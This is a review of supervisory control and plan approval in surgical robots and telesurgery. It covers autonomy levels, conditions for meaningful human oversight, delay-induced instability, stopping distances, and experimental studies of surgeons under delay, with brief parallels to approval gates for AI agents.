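# Approving a plan and letting the machine carry it out: evidence from telesurgery and its bearing on AI agents

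## Supervisory control, plan approval and meaningful oversight

In supervisory control, a person sets or approves a plan and a machine carries it out, making fast corrections on its own. Engineers developed the idea in the 1960s for remote manipulators, where commands and pictures can arrive late. Some surgical robots now work this way, and so do many AI agents, which are AI models that act through software tools or machines to complete a task. The agent proposes a course of action and waits for a person to permit it. The question is whether giving permission in advance leaves the person in meaningful control of what happens next. Surgery is a good place to look for an answer because the plans are explicit and hospitals have used plan-following robots for decades.

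Knee replacement with ROBODOC, a robot that mills bone, is a simple example of plan approval. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) describes the steps. A surgeon fixes titanium pins in the patient's leg as landmarks, and a CT scan records the pins and the bone. Software turns the scan into a three-dimensional plan of the cutter's motions, which the surgeon checks on a screen. In the operating room, the system uses the pins to line the plan up with the leg, a step called registration. The robot then mills the cavity for the implant while the surgeon watches. According to *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019), such a robot carries out its plan without human interruption except in an emergency.

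In telesurgery, the surgeon acts on a distant patient through a robot and a communication link. On patients today, this is mostly done by direct teleoperation, in which the robot continuously copies the surgeon's hand movements and does nothing on its own. Telesurgery therefore provides a good deal of evidence about delay but rather little about plan approval. Evidence on approval has to come partly from elsewhere, such as laboratory robots, machines that follow a plan a few metres away from the surgeon, and studies of people who supervise automation outside medicine.

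### Who makes the corrections

Yip and Das sort surgical robots into four modes according to how much the robot depends on the surgeon to guide it. Direct control is the mode of the da Vinci system, the best-known surgical robot. Its surgeon sits at a console, usually in the same operating room as the patient, and the software only translates hand movements into joint movements. (Most teleoperated surgery is thus not telesurgery.)

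In shared control, the surgeon and the robot act on the instrument at the same time. With the Steady Hand robot from Johns Hopkins University, the surgeon moves the tool and the robot adds a counterforce proportional to the force at the tip, which damps tremor. With the MAKO system, the surgeon moves a bone cutter freely until it reaches the edge of a permitted region, where the arm resists. Yip and Das see little technical reason for the surgeon to hold the cutter. They attribute the design to the American approval process and to how much of the procedure seemed safe to hand to a computer.

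Supervised autonomy is the surgical form of supervisory control. The surgeon gives high-level commands and the robot executes the motions. ROBODOC works this way on bone, and CyberKnife, a robot that aims radiation beams at tumours, does so without touching the patient. Under full autonomy the surgeon would have no role during the operation, and Yip and Das knew of no surgical system of that kind. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) describes a shorter spectrum for remote robots in general, from direct control to supervisory control.

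Delay was the first reason for moving along that spectrum. *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* (Sheridan) recounts that by 1965 laboratory experiments had shown that people have trouble steering a manipulator or vehicle through a time lag, and that the problem then arose on a real mission, with the lunar probe Surveyor. Operators can cope by making a small move, waiting for the picture to catch up and moving again, which is safe but slow. *Supervisory control of manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967) set out design concepts for a remote manipulator under a supervisor's control instead.

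Supervisory control handles delay by putting a second computer, with its own sensors, at the far end. The person sends it a goal and some limits, and it makes the rapid corrections there with negligible lag. Delay still slows the person in assigning tasks and finding out whether the machine has completed them, but it no longer affects the rapid corrections. Sheridan notes that the scheme helps even on a link without delay, since a machine about to hit or drop something may need to react faster than a distant person can.

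Sheridan models supervisory control on the relation between a human supervisor and a subordinate. The supervisor passes down goals, constraints, plans, contingencies and assumptions, and the subordinate reports back accomplishments, difficulties and concerns, with raw sensor data on request. He also describes a planning simulator on which an operator can try a manoeuvre repeatedly until satisfied, before committing the real machine to it. This is close to how surgeons now approve plans, except that Sheridan's operator writes the commands, while the surgeon in the knee operation checks a plan that software has written.

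Sheridan's later *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* (2021) gives the supervisor five functions, in order of time: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. In a CyberKnife treatment, the surgeon might plan by marking the tumour and the tissue to spare on a scan. Teaching means giving the machine the plan in a form it can execute; here the software would compute the beams and the surgeon would adjust the result. The surgeon would then monitor the treatment, intervene if something went wrong, and use the outcome to inform the next plan. Other versions of the list add diagnosis before intervention; a person has to work out what has gone wrong before responding sensibly. Approval comes between teaching and monitoring, so a system that only lets its supervisor approve plans leaves out most of the supervisor's job.

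### The scale of surgical autonomy

The usual scale for a surgical robot's autonomy runs from 0 to 5. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed it in *Science Robotics* in 2017, modeling it on the levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | Name | What the robot does | What remains for the surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Reproduces the surgeon's movements | Everything |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Guides or constrains movements | Continuous control of the tool |
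| 2 | Task autonomy | Performs a task that the surgeon has designated | Choosing the task, watching, overriding |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Generates a strategy for the task and carries it out | Selecting or approving the strategy, watching |
| 4 | High autonomy | Plans and performs a whole procedure | Supervision |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Performs a whole procedure without supervision | Nothing |

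Plan approval matters most at levels 2 and 3, but reviewers disagree about where existing machines belong. Ficuciello and colleagues put ROBODOC at level 2 and CyberKnife at level 3, because CyberKnife generates plans that the surgeon must review and approve. *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021) places most systems in or near clinical use at the two ends of the spectrum of autonomy, with da Vinci at one end and ROBODOC and CyberKnife at the other. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, 2021) describes commercial robotic surgery as still at level 0.

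Attanasio and colleagues distinguish automatic systems from autonomous ones, and this distinction may explain part of the disagreement. An automatic system behaves predictably, makes only small adjustments to outside conditions, and fails if those conditions change too much, whereas an autonomous system can change its plan. By that definition, a milling robot that follows a fixed path is arguably more automatic than autonomous, no matter how little the surgeon does while it cuts.

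This distinction probably matters more for oversight than the number on the scale. A surgeon who approves a fixed path has approved roughly the motions that will follow. STAR, an experimental robot that has stitched intestine in anaesthetised pigs, computes a suture plan from fluorescent markers in the tissue and adjusts it as the tissue moves. Whoever approves STAR's initial plan is therefore approving a starting point and a method of revising it. Soft tissue requires that flexibility, but it makes the plan on the screen a less reliable guide to what the robot will do.

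### Awareness, bias and the approval gate

A person who has approved a plan and now watches its execution needs situation awareness. Mica Endsley, whose 1995 account became the standard one, divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. A surgeon watching a milling robot might see that a pin has shifted (perception), realise that the plan no longer matches the bone (understanding), and foresee that the cutter will leave the intended region within seconds (anticipation). Failing to anticipate is enough to make the surgeon intervene late, even if the other two levels are intact. How well people maintain all three during long periods of watching is an empirical question.

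Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough independent checking, can spoil the decision earlier, at the moment of approval. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, adopt an older description of it, in which people use the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". More reliable machines make the bias worse, because people can reasonably turn their attention to other work when a system is nearly always right. A run of trouble-free cases can then lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness.

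Just seeing the machine's answer first can also bias a person's judgement towards it. Sterz and colleagues mention two possible remedies: make people think about the case for a while before they decide, or withhold the machine's output until they have formed their own view. The first seems to reduce the bias somewhat, but people like the system less. A surgeon who opens a finished plan has neither protection unless the hospital or the manufacturer builds one in.

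The counterpart in software is the approval gate, a point where an AI agent must wait for a person to permit the next action or plan. A coding agent may stop before each command that could delete files, or it may present a whole plan of changes, stop once for approval, and then carry it out alone. Both arrangements have a person "in the loop", but the person's task is quite different in each. How people use such gates in practice is again an empirical question.

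### When control is meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2013, the campaign group Article 36 gave the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. Few people would call this control, even though a person decides to fire each shot.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account of meaningful human control with two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons bear, so that if the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. One of the paper's examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but by detecting snow in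 the background, so its correct answers did not depend on the difference between the animals. By the same reasoning, a robot is not tracking what the surgeon cares about if it cuts a perfect cavity only because the leg happened not to move, and would have made the same cut if the leg had moved.

Their other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others can hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group has only one of the two kinds of understanding, so nobody is in control. A manufacturer and a surgeon could be in the same position.

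Participants in the weapons debate also disagree about whether advance approval is enough. Peter Asaro and others hold that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack, which is similar to requiring approval before every consequential action. Mark Roorda replied that humans can keep control without being involved at the moment of attack, provided that commanders follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, when they decide to deploy the weapon. This is similar to approving a plan.

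Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a decision taken earlier and elsewhere can count as control, because control in the morally relevant sense does not require closeness in time or space. But they do not accept that existing procedures make it count. A commander would have to know, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether enemies could tamper with it, and whether anyone could switch it off at once. A rule requiring commanders to assess all this does not make them able to. Their conclusion seems right for surgery and software too. Approving a plan in advance can be real control, but only if the person approving it understands the machine and the machine will behave as that person expects.

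Ficuciello and colleagues apply the idea of meaningful oversight to surgical robots. They do not count "perfunctory validation" by a person who lacks the time or the grounds for an informed judgement. They require more of the surgeon as the robot becomes more autonomous. At level 2, the surgeon must monitor the robot with hands off and override it promptly, which is harder with a robot like STAR in moving tissue than with ROBODOC in rigid bone. At level 3, the surgeon must also understand why the robot proposes a strategy, compare it with the alternatives and decide in time.

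Sterz and colleagues start from the view that the purpose of oversight is mainly to reduce risk. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms, and hold that a person provides it if and only if that person has four things: causal power over the system or its effects; epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what to do about it; self-control, including the ability to stay attentive; and fitting intentions. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

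### Five conditions for judging an approval

These accounts overlap a good deal. Put together and applied to plan approval, they yield five conditions for meaningful oversight.

1. The approver has the relevant information. This is the epistemic access of Sterz and colleagues. It covers the plan, the facts the plan relies on and the main ways it could fail.

2. The approver can judge that information. Tracing requires an understanding of the machine, and Ficuciello and colleagues require competence in the surgery. They point to an awkward case in microsurgery: automation could let less experienced surgeons join tiny vessels, but perhaps only highly experienced ones could tell whether the robot was doing it properly.

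3. The approver has real authority, and enough time, to refuse the plan or change it. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which nobody acts on the person's decision. An approval screen that nobody can decline without losing their place on the operating list would come close to one.

4. The machine does what the person approved. This carries over part of the tracking condition. It fails if the robot departs from the plan, and also if the plan was so vague that almost any behaviour would fit it.

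5. Someone can notice a departure and stop it in time. Causal power and attention have to last through the execution. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal mind wanders and the oversight fails.

This list does not include fitting intentions as a separate item. We can usually assume that a surgeon has them. Sterz and colleagues observe that people who must file a report whenever they override a machine may stop overriding it, and that someone who both uses a system and oversees it can have conflicting aims. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four requirements, suggests that making the oversight job more motivating and satisfying could make good intentions more likely.

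An approval can by itself satisfy the conditions on information, judgement and authority when the person gives it, but it cannot secure the other two. Whether the robot meets the standard set by the approved plan depends on its registration, sensors and software. If anyone notices a departure from the plan, it will be after the approval.

The information behind a plan can also go out of date. Yip and Das point out that a patient's anatomy may shift between the scan and the operation, and during the operation itself. A robot that then cuts exactly where the surgeon said is following a plan whose assumptions no longer hold. Following the plan exactly does not protect the patient in this case and may itself cause the harm. It helps to make the assumptions part of what the person approves, as Sheridan's list of things a supervisor communicates already implies, and to have the machine check them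 as it works. CyberKnife does something of this sort when it takes periodic X-ray images and corrects its aim for the patient's breathing.

A person has to check whatever the machine cannot. Li (2019) argues in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* that an emergency stop is not enough for this, because guiding a robot well requires richer means of correction. The person supervising need not be the one who approved the plan. In telesurgery, a bedside surgeon who knows what the remote surgeon approved may be a better choice, because the bedside surgeon sees the patient without delay and can take over by hand.

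## What delay does to control, stopping and plans

Round-trip delay is the time from a command until the person who gave it sees its effect. A long delay makes continuous steering unstable. It also lets a tool travel further after a fault before the surgeon can stop it, and the surgeon always sees the patient as they were a moment ago. Plan approval removes the instability, because the robot makes the fast corrections itself. It helps much less with stopping and out-of-date information.

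### Steering by a late picture

Suppose a surgeon is using direct teleoperation to hold an instrument on a target, and let x be the distance by which the instrument is off. The surgeon moves to reduce the error, and moves faster when it looks larger. If the picture is T seconds behind the commands, the simplest description is

dx/dt = −K x(t − T)

The left side is the rate at which the error changes. On the right, x(t − T) is the error T seconds ago, the latest the surgeon can see. K is the gain, or how hard the surgeon corrects. At a gain of 2 per second, the surgeon corrects an apparent error of 10 mm at 20 mm per second.

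The instrument's behavior depends on KT, the gain multiplied by the delay. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) describes the case where the gain is 1, so KT equals the delay. When KT is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the error dies away smoothly. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the instrument overshoots the target repeatedly, by less each time. At π/2 it can swing back and forth forever, and above π/2 the swings grow without limit. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) includes the gain explicitly in its stability condition, which amounts to KT < π/2.

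Both limits come from substituting a trial solution into the equation. At the edge of stability the instrument swings steadily, so the trial solution is x = cos(ωt), where ω is the rate of the swing in radians per second. The shortest delay for which this satisfies the equation is a quarter of a cycle, with ω = K, which gives KT = π/2. For a smooth return, the trial solution is x = e^(−rt), an error that decays at rate r. This works only if K = r e^(−rT). The right-hand side is never larger than 1/(eT), so a surgeon who corrects harder than that must overshoot.

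The table applies the limits to a fast, a slow and a very slow link. The last column assumes the highest gain that avoids overshoot.

| Round-trip delay | Largest stable gain | Largest gain without overshoot | Time to remove 95% of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 31 per second | 7.4 per second | 0.2 s |
| 0.5 s | 3.1 per second | 0.74 per second | 2.2 s |
| 3 s | 0.52 per second | 0.12 per second | 13 s |

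A surgeon cannot take full advantage of the fast link, because people need roughly 0.2 seconds to respond to what they see. Adding that lag to T lowers the stability limits to about 6.3 per second on the fast link, 2.2 at a half-second delay and 0.49 at three seconds. A surgeon who responds to a 10 mm error by moving at 20 mm per second would overshoot slightly on the fast link and then settle. At half a second, the instrument would swing back and forth many times before settling, and at three seconds each swing would be larger than the last. To stay stable at three seconds, the surgeon would have to respond to the same error at less than 5 mm per second. Avoiding overshoot would require a speed of about 1 mm per second.

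A small increase in delay can turn a fading swing into a growing one. The *Control Theory Tutorial* plots a loop of this kind with a gain of 5. The swing fades with a delay of 0.25, where the product of gain and delay is 1.25, and grows with a delay of 0.33, where the product is 1.65.

Real hands and robots are more complicated than this, because arms have inertia and people anticipate and adjust their gain. Adding a sense of touch can make control worse. Sheridan reports that continuous force feedback to the operator's hand causes instability when it arrives late.

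### Keeping the hand in control

The inequality suggests two ways of helping a surgeon who goes on steering, namely reducing the gain and hiding the delay.

Motion scaling reduces the gain by making the robot copy the hand's movements at a fraction of their size. At a scale of 0.2, moving the hand 10 mm moves the instrument 2 mm. In *Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation* (Richter, Orosco and Yip, 2019), 17 people used a da Vinci robot to move rings between pegs at a delay of 0.75 seconds. The researchers scored mistakes by severity, from 1 point for touching a peg to 20 for knocking one down. Reducing the scale from 0.2 to 0.1 lowered the average error score from 13.2 to 9.3 but lengthened the task from 93 seconds to 131. A variant that raised the scale whenever the hand moved quickly kept the lower error score and took 113 seconds.

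In *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery*, Lim, Richter and colleagues (2025) tested ten non-experts using a computer mouse at delays of up to 0.75 seconds. The best motion scale generally fell as the delay grew, as expected from the inequality, but it also differed between users at the same delay.

A predictive display hides part of the delay. *Review of Teleoperator Research* describes a version in which a computer model of the robot arm receives the same commands as the real arm, and a line drawing of the model appears at once over the delayed video. The operator steers by the drawing. Richter, Zhang and colleagues built a predictive display for the da Vinci and tested it on seven novices and three surgeons with a one-second delay (*Augmented Reality Predictive Displays to Help Mitigate the Effects of Delayed Telesurgery*, 2018). The participants finished a ring-moving task faster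 with the display, and their error rates did not change. Everyone used the display last, though, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

That display predicts the position of the instruments but not the tissue. A surgeon who pulls on a vessel sees the drawn instrument move immediately but has to wait to see the vessel stretch. Even the instruments were hard to draw accurately enough, and mismatches of less than a millimetre confused early users. The drawing therefore fades out when the instruments are nearly still, so the surgeon must rely on the delayed picture for fine work.

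### Moving and waiting

When the delay is long enough, people tend to stop steering continuously and wait for the picture to catch up after each small move. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, they switched to this "move-and-wait" strategy at a delay of about 1.5 seconds. The strategy avoids growing swings because each movement starts from an up-to-date view. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) found that most operators adopted it spontaneously, and that he could accurately predict how long a task would take with delay from measurements made without delay.

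The cost is roughly

extra time = N × (T + r)

where N is the number of movements that the operator has to check before going on, T is the round-trip delay and r is the operator's reaction time. For ten movements and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the extra time is 7 seconds at a delay of half a second and 32 seconds at a delay of three seconds.

Ferrell's manipulator could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the work with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. He delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running video tape from one machine, which recorded it, to a second, which played it back. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and lowered a plate over a peg. With the delay, the tasks took about ten times as long. The total time rose linearly with the number of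 waits, and each wait added slightly more than the delay itself.

In the plate task, a tighter hole significantly increased positioning time when there was a delay, but made no clear difference without one. Black's operators had also learned to judge depth on the flat screen by jiggling an object around its final position, which the delay made impossible. Both findings matter for surgery because surgeons would have to wait most often during the delicate parts of a procedure.

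### Sending a goal instead of motions

Under supervisory control, the number of waits depends on how many instructions the person sends, and one instruction can cover many movements. If the person sends a single goal instead of commanding each of the ten movements in the example above, the extra time at three seconds of delay falls from 32 seconds to about 3.

The size of each instruction therefore matters a good deal. *Integrating AI Planning for Telepresence with Time Delays* (Johnston and Rabe, 2006) describes a planning assistant for people who supervise Robonaut, a humanoid NASA robot, through delays of 2 to 10 seconds. Johnston and Rabe point out that waiting for the robot to finish each task lengthens the job by the ratio of the delay to the task's duration. With a three-second delay, one-second tasks would take four times as long, while one-minute tasks would take only 5% longer.

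The robot's local corrections also solve the stability problem. In the simple model, a controller beside the patient that responds to an error within 5 milliseconds is stable up to a gain of 314 per second, however far away the surgeon is.

An early experiment suggests the saving in time is less certain. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967), two people used simulated fingers to pick up a block and fit it into a hole with a delay of 12.8 seconds. They could steer throughout or leave parts of the job to three automatic routines, which found the hole and grasped and released the block. With the routines, one subject sent 16 commands instead of 24 but took 286 seconds instead of 230. The other sent about 21 instead of 30 and took about the same time either way.

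Both subjects found the job much easier with the routines. But they still waited to confirm that each step had worked, and the routines were slow, adding about half to the completion time even when there was no delay. McCandlish also saw some signs of carelessness in the error counts, though the difference between working with and without the routines was not statistically significant. Two subjects on a 1960s simulation are weak evidence about surgeons. In general, however, someone who checks every step waits through the delay each time, rather than once for the whole plan, but has more opportunities to catch a mistake.

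### How far a tool travels before it stops

Suppose that a robot is carrying out an approved plan and something goes wrong. The tool keeps moving while the picture reaches the surgeon, while the surgeon notices and reacts, and while the stop command travels back. The distance is

d = v × (h + T)

where v is the speed of the tool, h is the time the surgeon takes to notice and react, and T is again the round-trip delay. The table assumes a speed of 5 mm per second and one second to notice and react. It leaves out the distance the tool needs for braking.

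| Round-trip delay | Travel while the surgeon notices and reacts | Travel because of the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 5 mm | 0.25 mm | 5.25 mm |
| 0.5 s | 5 mm | 2.5 mm | 7.5 mm |
| 3 s | 5 mm | 15 mm | 20 mm |

On the fast link, the surgeon's reaction time accounts for 95% of the stopping distance. A perfect link would shorten that distance by only a quarter of a millimetre, whereas taking three seconds to notice the fault instead of one would add a centimetre. A surgeon standing beside the robot would therefore need almost the same distance to stop it. The network adds more distance than the surgeon only on the very slow link.

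One second may be optimistic. Sheridan notes that an operator can have great difficulty telling that a component has begun to fail, because the component may not be in use at the time or an abnormal reading may come from trouble elsewhere in the system. Black's arm, which gave no force feedback, could get stuck against an immovable object, and an operator might waste several moves and waits before discovering it. At 3.5 seconds a wait, h would be well over ten seconds.

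The formula also gives a maximum safe speed for the tool. If the nearest structure it must not touch is 2 mm away, and noticing and reacting takes one second, that speed is 1.9, 1.3 or 0.5 mm per second at the three delays. These speeds are very slow for most cutting, so a better option is a sensor at the patient's side that stops the tool without waiting for the surgeon. If the sensor acts within 10 milliseconds, a tool moving at 5 mm per second would travel only 0.05 mm before stopping. But the sensor can respond only to faults its designers foresaw, so the surgeon still has to catch any others.

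A robot carrying out an approved plan needs to stop or move to a safe position by itself when it loses contact with the operator, because it can otherwise carry on and no stop command will reach it. In direct teleoperation, the robot can hold still when the link breaks, because it has no new hand movements to copy.

Checking the plan more carefully beforehand may make a fault less likely, but it does not shorten any of these distances. Once a fault has happened, they depend on the tool's speed, the surgeon's attention and whatever can stop the robot locally.

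### When the plan goes stale

An approved plan is stale once its assumptions about the world no longer hold, such as when anatomy shifts after the scan. A rough measure of the danger is the target's speed multiplied by the age of the information.

An organ that moves as the patient breathes might swing 1 cm to either side of its average position 12 times a minute. These figures are for illustration and do not come from a patient. If the motion is sinusoidal, the top speed is 2π times the 10 mm swing times 0.2 cycles per second, or about 12.6 mm per second. A view that is 0.3 seconds old can be wrong by almost 4 mm. At the three delays in the tables above, the largest possible errors are about 0.6, 6 and 19 mm.

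Delay is much less of a problem with bone. Once the team has fixed a leg in place and registered the plan to it, the bone should still be where the plan has it ten minutes later. Delay hardly matters unless something shifts, such as the leg or a landmark pin, and the robot can check for that. A surgeon can therefore take time to approve a plan for rigid anatomy, whereas moving tissue may no longer match the plan by the time the surgeon has finished studying it.

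Breathing repeats, so a robot can track it or wait for the same point in each breath. Changes that the operation causes are harder to predict. Pulling on tissue stretches it and cutting lets it spring apart, so later steps of a plan may depend on how the earlier ones turned out. Richter and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody could model tissue as a rigid body or predict it accurately. Lim and colleagues consider both supervisory control and predictive displays unsuitable for unstructured surgical settings because both rely on accurate models of the surroundings. This seems too sweeping for supervisory control, because a robot that measures the tissue as it works needs a much less accurate forecast than one that follows a fixed path. Experimental robots such as STAR already re-plan in this way.

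Re-planning raises the question of who approves the new plan. One answer comes from Johnston and Rabe's software assistant, in which a plan is a list of tasks, such as picking up a handrail or pressing a button, each with conditions that must hold before it starts. The supervisor can send new commands before the robot has confirmed the old ones, and the software assumes for now that the robot will succeed. It also checks for signs that this assumption has failed. If the robot loses the use of an arm, for example, the software warns the supervisor that the plan no longer works.

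The assistant then leaves the decision to the supervisor, on a principle of "no surprises". When the supervisor requests a new plan, the software discards its assumptions, returns to the last state the robot confirmed, and plans from there. In one demonstration, the right arm became unavailable after the first goal, and the new plan used the left arm for the remaining work. A late confirmation by itself triggers only a notice, since the cause may just be a gap in communication.

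Johnston and Rabe could leave the timing to the supervisor because handrails don't move. In surgery, whether the surgeon can control the timing depends on how long a plan stays accurate enough compared with how long approval takes. If the tool may be off by no more than 1 mm and the tissue moves at 12.6 mm per second, a fixed target position can go out of tolerance in 0.08 seconds. Nobody can approve corrections that quickly, even in the same room. As with STAR, the surgeon has to approve in advance a method of following the tissue and limits on how far the robot may depart from the original plan. If the tissue drifts by only 1 mm a minute, the robot can pause and show the surgeon a revised plan, as long as the patient can safely wait.

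## Experiments on surgeons working under delay

Researchers have studied how surgeons cope with delay by adding a known delay between a person's controls and a real or simulated robot, then timing a task. The experiments all use direct teleoperation, mostly with delays below half a second. Performance generally worsens as the delay grows, but proposed limits on acceptable delay in surgery range from 100 to 700 milliseconds (ms).

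### Operating on a moving platform

*Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues, 2022) set the strictest of these limits. Earlier experiments had used stationary targets, but organs move with breathing and heartbeat, so Nankaku and colleagues put their tasks on a platform that moved sideways 12 times a minute with an amplitude of 1 cm, the same motion as in the breathing example above.

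The participants were 20 medical students and junior doctors who had never led an operation, 10 young surgeons who had done keyhole surgery but never with a robot, and 5 senior surgeons with robotic experience. One person dropped out after a training simulator malfunctioned, leaving 34. Each performed four tasks with a prototype surgical robot, at delays of 0, 70, 100, 150, 200 and 300 ms. Each delay above zero included about 50 ms for compressing and decompressing the video.

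| Task | 0 ms | 70 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | Increase from 0 to 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching nine holes in order, one hand | 18.8 s | 23.3 s | 23.9 s | 27.9 s | 48% |
| Lifting a rope by its marks, two hands | 39.6 s | 44.9 s | 47.5 s | 53.8 s | 36% |
| Moving sticks between holes, one hand | 27.2 s | 32.1 s | 34.1 s | 42.3 s | 56% |
| Passing rings from hand to hand and onto rods | 40.7 s | 47.0 s | 51.2 s | 58.7 s | 44% |

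Times kept rising at delays of 200 and 300 ms, and the instruments travelled further as participants overshot and came back. Faults, such as dropping a ring or gripping the rope in the wrong place, changed much less up to 200 ms, then rose steeply between 200 and 300 ms. Nankaku and colleagues suggest that participants limited their faults at the shorter delays by taking more time and making more movements.

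They concluded that delays of up to 100 ms may be acceptable, mainly because task times differed significantly between 100 and 150 ms but not between 70 and 100 ms. However, the first interval is 50 ms wide and the second only 30 ms. In the ring task, the time rose by 1.4 seconds per 10 ms of added delay between 70 and 100 ms and by 1.5 seconds per 10 ms between 100 and 150 ms, so the rate barely changed at the proposed limit. Performance in the other three tasks did worsen faster above 100 ms. All four tasks were already significantly slower at 70 ms than without delay, though the video without delay also bypassed compression, which may account for some of the difference.

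Nankaku and colleagues also compared experienced surgeons working under delay with less experienced people working without it. At 100 ms, the robotic surgeons took 41.4 seconds over the rings, against 44.4 for the students and junior doctors and 36.7 for the keyhole surgeons. At 150 ms they were significantly slower than the undelayed keyhole surgeons in every task. The abstract goes further and states that experienced surgeons with more than 100 ms of delay could outperform less experienced ones without any. The times show rough equality with beginners at best, and five robotic surgeons are too few to establish even that. (Moving rings also leaves out most of what makes a senior surgeon worth consulting.)

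Another weakness of the design is that everyone met the delays in the same rising order and knew how long they were. Practice would have made the longer delays look less harmful, and tiredness would have made them look worse. Each participant repeated the series four times in that same order, so the repetition does not separate these effects from the effect of delay. The delay was also constant, without the variation (jitter) or lost data of a real network.

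### Simulators and longer delays

Experiments on simulators have produced higher limits for delay. Xu, Perez and colleagues (2014) had 16 medical students dissect tissue and drive a needle on the dV-Trainer, which simulates the da Vinci robot, in *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance*. The students worked under delays from 0 to 1,000 ms, in steps of 100 ms, presented in random order, and did not know which delay they had.

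Time, movement and errors all rose gradually with delay, and an exponential curve fitted the average times and movements very closely. The curve has no point at which performance suddenly fails, so someone has to decide how much deterioration is too much. All the students judged delays of up to 300 ms safe, about 70% accepted 400 to 500 ms, and fewer than 20% accepted 800 ms or more. Medical students have little basis for judging what would be safe in a patient, though they can tell when a task is hard to control. Xu and colleagues called delays of up to 200 ms ideal. From 800 ms they considered surgery quite difficult and preferred to have the distant expert advise a local surgeon.

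Perez, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of delay on telesurgical performance*, used the same simulator with 37 surgeons recruited at robotics congresses. Each surgeon did four exercises once without delay and then twice with a single, randomly assigned delay between 100 and 1,000 ms. On the last attempt, the average time was 156 seconds with a 100 ms delay and 311 seconds with a 500 ms delay. Compared with their own first attempts, surgeons were measurably slower at delays of 300 ms or more and made more errors at 500 ms or more. Few finished the tasks at delays above 700 ms.

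The 300 ms figure is probably too high. The whole group's first attempts, made without a delay, took 207 seconds on average, and the surgeons who then worked with a 100 ms delay were about a quarter faster than that. Practice is the obvious explanation. It would also have hidden the harm from short delays, in which case 300 ms is roughly where that harm began to outweigh the benefit of practice.

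Dropouts are another problem. *Using Simulators to Measure Communication Latency Effects in Robotic Telesurgery* (Smith and Chauhan, 2012), an interim report on a very similar experiment, had complete results under delay for only 21 of 54 participants. Some ran out of time and others found the experiment too taxing. If the people who struggled most were the most likely to leave, the averages for long delays make the technology look better than it is.

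Smith and Chauhan expected experienced robotic surgeons to cope better with delay but found no sign that they did. However, the study had at most five people at any one delay, and Smith and Chauhan judged the relationship by eye from a scatter plot. Experience did not significantly predict performance without delay either. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that experience is useless under delay, but it does give reason not to assume that experience helps.

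Researchers also interpret the same results differently. Nankaku and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Anvari, a Canadian pioneer of remote surgery, as evidence that even a 500 ms delay could be acceptable. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh, 2026) cites the same experiment as evidence that completion times and errors increase significantly above 300 ms. Both interpretations can be right, because a surgeon can finish a task at a delay that makes the work slower and less accurate.

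### Model organs, pigs and cadavers

Some experiments have used tasks closer to an operation than moving pegs. In *Reappraisal of telesurgery in the era of high‐speed, high‐bandwidth, secure communications*, Takahashi, Hakamada and colleagues (2022) had 11 surgeons remove a model gallbladder and stitch a model intestine, both locally and over 150 km of fibre. The remote link added 29 ms of delay, only 4 ms of it from the network. Removing the gallbladder took 1,247 seconds remotely and 1,156 locally, and the stitching took 610 and 599. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with so few surgeons a small slowdown could easily go undetected.

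*Influence of network latency and bandwidth on robot-assisted laparoscopic telesurgery* (Wang, Ai and colleagues) reports 108 operations on pigs over a 3,000 km link between Beijing and Sanya. Surgeons completed all of them without anyone taking over locally, despite two breakdowns caused by lost data. But 93 ran at the link's natural delay of about 170 ms. Six surgeons experienced in robotic surgery also did a set of tasks at delays of 170, 270 and 320 ms. At 320 ms they reported significantly more effort and time pressure, although the scores were still low, at about 3 out of 20.

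Wang and colleagues took 320 ms as the upper limit, and did not test longer delays because the added workload suggested that safety was already declining. They did not follow up the pigs, so they would have missed a stitch that leaked a few days later.

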